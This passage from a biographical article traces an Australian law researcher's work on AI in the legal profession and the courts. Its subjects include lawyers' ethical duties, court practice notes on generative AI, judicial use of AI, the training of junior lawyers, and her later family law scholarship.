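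The same year they published a longer article, subtitled "Becoming the AI-Enhanced Lawyer", in the University of Tasmania Law Review. In November 2020, Legg and Bell published a book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Legal Profession*, which explained what AI is and what lawyers do, then considered which parts of that work AI would affect. It drew examples from Britain, North America, Australia, China and Europe.

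Legg and Bell divided a lawyer's job into tasks. If a program reviews contracts faster than a person, it can change a lawyer's daily work without making the lawyer redundant. In the final chapter, they grouped what lawyers still offer under expertise, ethics and human value. Of the three, expertise is the most exposed to better software, because it consists largely of knowing the law and applying it to facts. Ethics is more secure, because lawyers owe duties to clients and courts, and a regulator can discipline a lawyer who breaks them.

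### Who is responsible for the software

Bell's first major article with Rogers, *The Ethical AI Lawyer* (Rogers and Bell, 2019), examined those duties. Australian regulators had made few special rules for AI, so the general rules of conduct applied, and each lawyer was responsible for using AI properly. Rogers and Bell asked whether lawyers could realistically meet that responsibility.

Document review was the most established use. In large lawsuits each side must hand over relevant documents, but can hold back privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. Lawyers or their suppliers label some of the documents, and the software learns to classify the rest. Studies had found this faster and more accurate than human review, and Rogers and Bell thought lawyers might already have an ethical obligation to use it for very large collections. But if the software classifies a privileged letter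 as safe to disclose, the lawyer is responsible for the error, even if a supplier trained the software.

They used a model by the psychologist James Rest to organise the problem. In the model, ethical behaviour has four components. A person has to notice an ethical issue, judge what would be right, be motivated to put doing right ahead of other goals, and have the skill and persistence to act. A lawyer can fail at any of these. For example, a lawyer who knows that the software makes mistakes may still skip the checks because the client wants a lower bill.

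The problem is hard to notice with AI. Suppliers have little reason to advertise their products' flaws and may keep their methods secret. Even when suppliers explain their methods, most lawyers lack the technical knowledge to assess the explanation, and some machine-learning systems may be impossible for anyone to interpret. People also tend to assume that a computer is neutral and accurate. In large firms, each lawyer already sees only part of a case, and automation can hide more of it.

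Rogers and Bell identified two professional duties as especially hard to meet. Solicitors must be competent, which now seemed to require some understanding of their tools. They must also be independent, and a lawyer who simply accepts the precedent a program ranks as most relevant may not be exercising independent judgement. In 2012 the American Bar Association had added the benefits and risks of technology to the things lawyers should keep up with, without specifying how much they had to know. Solicitors in New South Wales had to complete ten units of professional education a year, with at least one in each of four fields, none of which was technology. Like the children's lawyers Bell had interviewed, they had little guidance on how to perform their duty.

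Some psychologists consider Rest's model too rational. They think people mostly make moral choices by intuition and under the influence of those around them, and rarely deliberate as he described. Rogers and Bell replied that Rest never meant the components to be a sequence of steps, and that he included emotion in each. They also used a later version by Hugh Breakey, which takes account of how a workplace can help or hinder ethical conduct. This answers much of the criticism. The model still only shows where lawyers might go wrong, and the article has no data on how often they do.

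Holding lawyers responsible for software they cannot inspect gives them a reason to check its results and gives the client someone to hold to account, though it may seem unfair. In document review, a lawyer can check a sample of the results without understanding how the program works. Checking is much harder when the program predicts the outcome of a trial, because there is no correct answer to compare the prediction with until the trial is over. The case for leaving responsibility with the individual lawyer is therefore stronger for tools whose results the lawyer can readily check.

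After generative AI arrived, Rogers and Bell returned to the subject in *Becoming, Doing, Being* (2025) to examine what the technology means for lawyers' professional identity.

### Coders and new kinds of law firm

Software developers can sell services that look much like a lawyer's without accepting a lawyer's obligations. Rogers and Bell pointed out in 2019 that society traditionally gave professionals some protection from competition in exchange for high standards. If developers can enter the market without meeting those standards, lawyers lose that protection, and clients may lose more. Bell's family law article cited research by Tahlia Gordon, who found that some Australian websites offering family law help looked professional but either didn't disclose that their providers weren't lawyers or did so only in obscure places. It was also unclear who would be liable if a program failed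 to tell a user about a valuable claim.

Bell and Rogers discussed the regulation of these providers in a 2021 article, *"Fit and proper" coders?* The title refers to the character test that Australians must pass to be admitted as lawyers. Applying it to developers would be awkward, because a lawyer advises one client at a time, while a mistake in a program can affect every user. Checking the product would catch problems that checking the developer's character would not. But strict rules could remove cheap services from people who have no alternative.

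The FLIP researchers also studied how legal practices were changing. For the 2019 topic, Rogers and Bell interviewed people leading change across the profession. For the 2021 topic, Bell and Marina Nehme, another FLIP researcher, interviewed 24 partners or their delegates at firms that described themselves as innovative. According to the Law Society of NSW, the interviewees talked about pricing, communication and firm culture as well as new technology. The study recorded what these firms believed made them innovative, but without a comparison group of ordinary firms, it could not test whether they were right.

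### Courts go online

During the COVID-19 pandemic, remote justice went from a proposal to a daily necessity. Bell's 2019 article had already covered the arguments for online mediation between separated parents. Online mediation keeps the parents physically apart, which matters when one accuses the other of violence, and it may reduce the effect of a power imbalance. A Queensland pilot had combined video with shared documents and a whiteboard as early as 2011. But mediation is more voluntary than a court hearing, and in 2020 judges had to move contested cases online as well.

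Bell and Legg surveyed judges of Australia's federal courts about remote proceedings. They published a summary of the findings in 2020 and an article, *Judging During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, in 2022. Judges are well placed to say whether they could manage a hearing and assess a witness on a screen, but less able to say whether a parent at home understood what was happening or was free to speak.

In *"Part of The Future"* (2021), Bell dealt separately with children's interests in remote family proceedings. Since judges seldom see the children, a hearing by video changed less for most children than for their parents. The larger risk was to children's conversations with their lawyers and family report writers, because a child who speaks by video from a parent's house may not have privacy.

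## Courts, judges and generative AI, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, five months before the public release of ChatGPT, Bell and her colleagues Lyria Bennett Moses, Michael Legg, Monika Zalnieriute and Jacob (Jake) Silove published *AI Decision-Making and the Courts*, a guide to AI for judges, tribunal members and court administrators. Legg led the team, according to UNSW's *AI Insider*. The publisher was the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration (AIJA), which runs education programs for judges and court staff.

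Bennett Moses, a UNSW professor who works on law and technology, had already worked with Bell on two AI policy submissions, which UNSW's staff page lists. In 2019 they and Zalnieriute were among eight people who responded to an Australian Human Rights Commission white paper on the governance of AI. In 2020 they and six others, including Legg and Rogers, wrote to the federal industry department about its AI action plan. Bell and Zalnieriute also wrote a 2021 book chapter on technology and the judicial role.

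### A guide made of questions

The team surveyed AIJA members and held online roundtables to find out what they wanted to know, according to a library catalogue's summary of the guide. The guide first explains the technology, from rule-based expert systems to machine learning. It then covers how courts use AI, and how parties, lawyers and legislators use it in ways that affect the courts. Bell and three colleagues later gave examples in a submission from the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession and UNSW Law & Justice (2025). Lawyers use AI for research and drafting, and outsiders can use it to look for patterns in judges' decisions. Courts could use it to sort incoming cases, guide the public or write parts of a judgment, such as the summary of earlier steps in the case.

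The last part of the guide assesses these uses against the values of the judicial system. Courts should work in public, answer for their decisions, treat people impartially and equally, give each side a fair hearing, work efficiently, and be accessible to the people who need them. These values can conflict. If a court uses software to rank new applications by urgency, the court may deal with its caseload faster, but a person whose application is ranked low may wait months without knowing why or having a chance to object.

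The guide lists questions for a court to work through before it decides whether to install such software. They cover the problem AI would solve, the setting and the values at stake. Bennett Moses told UNSW that framed questions were a better approach than rules. Questions can outlast a particular product, and they leave each court in control of its own affairs. But they are not binding, and a court desperate to reduce its backlog can still buy the software after answering all of them. By 2025 Bell, Bennett Moses and Legg were describing principles alone as "helpful but insufficient".

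The Supreme Court of Victoria refers to the guide in its AI guidelines for litigants, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. The Commission, which advises the state government on changes to the law, described the guide as the first detailed one on AI in Australian courts and tribunals. It also drew on the guide for the judicial values in its consultation paper, *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals*.

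The team revised the guide in December 2023, and AIJA moved it online in 2024 to make updates easier. Vicki McNamara, a UNSW researcher, joined Bell, Bennett Moses and Legg as an author of the 2026 edition, while Silove and Zalnieriute are no longer listed. Most of the latest changes are in the chapters on AI tools and their uses in courts. The chapter on judicial values needed only adjustments for consistency.

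AIJA's entry for the 2024 web edition does not list Bell as an author. She is listed first for the 2023 revision and the 2026 edition, but both lists are alphabetical, so her position does not show that she did most of the work.

### The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession

Bell became deputy director of UNSW's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession on 18 March 2024. UNSW (2024) announced that she would lead the centre's work with Legg, its director, and McNamara, its senior research associate. Bell said she was looking forward to research that would "provide support to legal professionals". UNSW's staff page now lists her as an associate professor in the heading, but still as a senior lecturer in the biography.

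The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession soon came to focus mainly on the problems generative AI causes in litigation. In its *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout* (2025), McNamara reviewed the misuse of the technology in legal proceedings. Such a review can show the kinds of mistakes people make, but it cannot give an error rate, because nobody records the documents that were written with a chatbot's help and caused no trouble.

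### Rules for lawyers and litigants

In January 2025 Bell, Bennett Moses, Legg and McNamara answered the Victorian Law Reform Commission's questions about AI in the state's courts and tribunals. They wrote as researchers, not on behalf of UNSW. Their submission describes several recent cases, including one in which a defendant had used AI to produce a false employment reference for a bail application. In another, a woman without a lawyer filed an AI-assisted application that cited some cases that did not exist, and had apologised in advance for that possibility. Self-represented people often caused such problems, even where courts had issued guidance, so the researchers wanted advice and training aimed at this group.

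The Supreme Court of New South Wales had just adopted stricter rules. Its practice note, which took effect on 3 February 2025, prohibited using generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements or to verify citations. Experts needed the court's permission to use it in drafting a report. The court also barred people from entering certain confidential material, including documents produced under subpoena, into a generative AI program.

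The researchers doubted that bans were necessary. They thought lawyers' professional duties and the crime of perjury might be enough to ensure that evidence and citations were true, which was the court's aim. They also warned that the rule on confidential material could cover the secure software that lawyers already used to sort documents in large cases, and expected that the court might have to amend the rule. According to Wolters Kluwer (2025), a review was under way by November 2025, and the announcement linked to the Centre's resources.

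Perjury is a weak substitute for the ban on AI-written witness statements, because it punishes only people who knowingly swear to something false. A witness who asks a chatbot to tidy her statement may end up with an account more certain than her memory, and sincerely believe it. Lawyers who draft statements create a similar risk, but they have professional duties to the court. The researchers' argument is stronger for citations, since a lawyer who files an invented case has already breached a duty, whatever software produced it.

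They were also wary of requiring everyone to disclose their use of AI. Word processors and legal practice software increasingly include it, and many users do not realise when they are relying on it. A blanket rule would therefore produce accidental breaches and a pile of declarations about grammar checkers. The researchers conceded that a general duty might be a simple way to find the risky uses. They preferred requirements in proportion to the risk, and described two foreign models:

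- In Singapore, people may use generative AI for court documents if they check the output. They must be ready to tell the court which parts it produced and how they verified them.
- The Illinois Supreme Court relies on its existing rules. It can penalise anyone who files a baseless submission, with or without AI.

The Federal Court of Australia later took an approach much closer to Singapore's than to New South Wales's. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, dated 16 April 2026, recognises that the technology could reduce costs and widen access to justice. The court may order disclosure in some cases and expects people to be open about AI-generated images and multimedia, according to The Lawyer Mag.

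The researchers' call for national consistency has had less success. They had warned that lawyers and witnesses might find a tool allowed in one court and forbidden in another. After the Federal Court issued its practice note, the law firm Clayton Utz still warned lawyers and litigants, in *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model*, that their obligations differed between jurisdictions. The federal family courts have their own practice direction.

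Bell, Legg and McNamara returned to the subject in "Putting the GenAI back into the bottle?", a 2026 article on how judges regulate generative AI in legal proceedings. The same year they made a submission to the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body in England and Wales, about the use of AI to prepare court documents.

### Should judges use it?

Bell and her co-authors argued that courts should accept limits like those they impose on others, so if lawyers have to disclose their use of AI, judges should too. They called it "imperative" for courts to disclose AI in their own processes, even for mundane tasks such as filing. This is stricter than their position on litigants, but a court chooses its systems and should know what they contain. They thought a general notice stating the type of system and where the court uses it would be enough.

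Their most important argument about judging is that judges and engineers mean different things by an explanation. A judge has to give reasons, which are supposed to justify the result. To engineers, "explainable AI" usually means a simpler model that approximates how a complex system produced its output. Such a model might show that a person's postcode raised their risk score, but not whether a court should take postcodes into account.

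Some technical explanations can still help the people affected. A person refused a fee waiver might learn that the program would have granted it if their income had been $50 a week lower, which gives them something specific to check or challenge.

The researchers concluded that courts should generally avoid AI that lacks some form of explainability, except where a human is entirely accountable for the output or where people can quickly and easily get a human to review it. They also wrote, without repeating the exceptions, that courts should not use systems that are "unable to provide explanation". A chatbot can produce a plausible explanation on request, but this may not be how it arrived at its answer. The rule without exceptions could therefore bar chatbots, but the first exception could let judges use them for almost any task in chambers, because the judge is always accountable for the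 judgment.

They were no more confident that human oversight would make a biased system fair. A judge who sees a program's recommendation first may stay close to it, while one who works out the sentence independently has little use for the program. People also disagree about whether a fair sentence should match earlier sentences for similar crimes or take full account of what is unusual about the offender. UNSW lists a 2026 chapter by Bell and Legg on AI and judicial impartiality, in a Cambridge handbook that Zalnieriute co-edited, and their Bond Law Review article on generative AI and judgment writing, "The Giving of Reasons".

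Judges disagree about how far they may use generative AI. In November 2024 the Chief Justice of New South Wales, Andrew Bell, issued guidelines prohibiting judges in the state from using it to formulate reasons, analyse evidence for a judgment, or edit or proofread a judgment. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that official guidance in England and Wales accepts that generative AI could be "a potentially useful secondary tool". Judges there do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

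Sir Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, uploads each finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks it to check for clarity and consistency. He said the tool was not always right but often found possible improvements, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). A judge in Sydney who did this would breach the 2024 guidelines. Birss's practice would probably satisfy the Centre's researchers if the courts told the public about the chatbot, because he decides the case and writes his reasons before using it.

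Sir Geoffrey Vos, another senior English judge, wants to go further. In an August 2026 lecture, he argued that lawyers and judges have "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace" AI because it can make their work cheaper and faster, which he saw as a matter of access to justice (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). Bell and her co-authors also hoped AI would improve access to justice, but they pointed out that people who cannot afford a lawyer may depend on free, less reliable AI products while wealthier opponents pay for better ones.

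Vos would resist decisions by machines alone unless the parties give fully informed consent, according to the Law Society of NSW's text of the lecture. Bennett Moses has a more basic objection. She told UNSW that even if AI produced perfect-looking decisions that everyone liked, "you'd still have a process problem", because replacing the judge would conflict with the rule of law. In its submission, the Centre draws on her work to make the similar point that a human process is sometimes important in itself.

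Consent largely answers Bennett Moses's objection when two companies are arguing about an invoice, because they could already have agreed to a private arbitrator. Consent is a much weaker answer in a parenting dispute, where the child has not agreed to anything. The objection also does not depend on the software being bad at law. This makes it more durable than the Supreme Court of Victoria's stated ground for not using AI to write reasons, which is that AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". That ground will become harder to defend as AI gets better at legal analysis.

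In February 2026 the Victorian Law Reform Commission announced its recommendation that the state's Chief Justice consider public guidelines for judges that would prohibit AI for judicial decision-making but allow it in a supporting role. The Supreme Court had told the Commission that it had no plans for such guidelines, and the Magistrates' Court took the same position. The Commission quoted the Centre's researchers, the Human Rights Law Centre and the state's law society among those in favour of guidelines. There is no sign that the researchers' submission was decisive.

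Most of this debate is still about what judges might do. Justice Emilios Kyrou of the Federal Court said in 2026 that generative AI had not yet had a "significant impact" on how Australian judges and tribunal members personally do their work (Neilson, 2026, *'Lack of uniformity'*). England is moving faster. On 9 October 2026, its senior judges issued a position statement on judicial use of AI, which the law firm CMS described as a cautious green light.

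### What becomes of junior lawyers

The Centre's researchers thought lawyers' existing ethical duties were adequate for AI, but that lawyers did not understand well enough how those duties applied. Technology was still not a compulsory field of continuing education, and the 2025 submission proposed making it one. It also proposed a technology certificate for lawyers, like those of LTC4, a British not-for-profit organisation that had issued more than 38,000.

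*Becoming, Doing, Being*, which Bell and Rogers published in November 2025, describes a bargain between the legal profession and its recruits. New lawyers accept years of study, close supervision and the threat of discipline. In return, they can expect interesting work, a good income, status and a sense of mastery. If generative AI takes over some of that work, the rewards become less certain and people may be less willing to accept the demands, a problem that a training course cannot solve. This also matters to the public, because the state lets the profession regulate itself on the understanding that its members will meet high standards.

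Bell and Rogers expected AI's effects to depend on the workplace, including whether a firm supports the use of AI or its lawyers use it covertly. They did not predict that the bargain would collapse. Even before AI, they noted, commercial pressure and large organisations had changed what it meant to be a lawyer. They found very little research on lawyers and generative AI, so they relied partly on studies of other professions and older technology. A survey of applicants could begin to test whether students are turning away from law because of AI.

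The article also reports 2024 tests of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, who found that every product sometimes gave wrong or invented answers. Lawyers could use the tools as a first step but had to check the results. Those products are now old, but better software does not remove the training problem created by the need to check, because junior lawyers have traditionally learned to recognise a bad answer by doing the research themselves.

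The Centre has since turned to the training and supervision of lawyers. In 2025 Bell, Legg and McNamara published *New skills for new suits*, a report on preparing new lawyers for practice. In 2026 they published *Making Supervision Work for Everyone*, and Bell and V. Shah wrote an article on supervision for the Law Management Journal.

### Parents and children again

Bell kept publishing on family law throughout this period. She wrote the 2025 textbook *Family Law in Australia* with six co-authors, including Georgina Dimopoulos, who had criticised *Re Jamie* for paying too little attention to the child's right to decide.

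Much of Bell's recent family law work is about who counts as a parent. She had written about this question in 2015 and again in 2019, when the High Court decided a case about a sperm donor. She contributed a chapter on Australia to the 2025 book *Law of Parenthood*. In 2026 she and C. Fenton-Glynn wrote the Australian report for a Swiss Institute of Comparative Law project on legal parentage across borders, according to UNSW's staff page.
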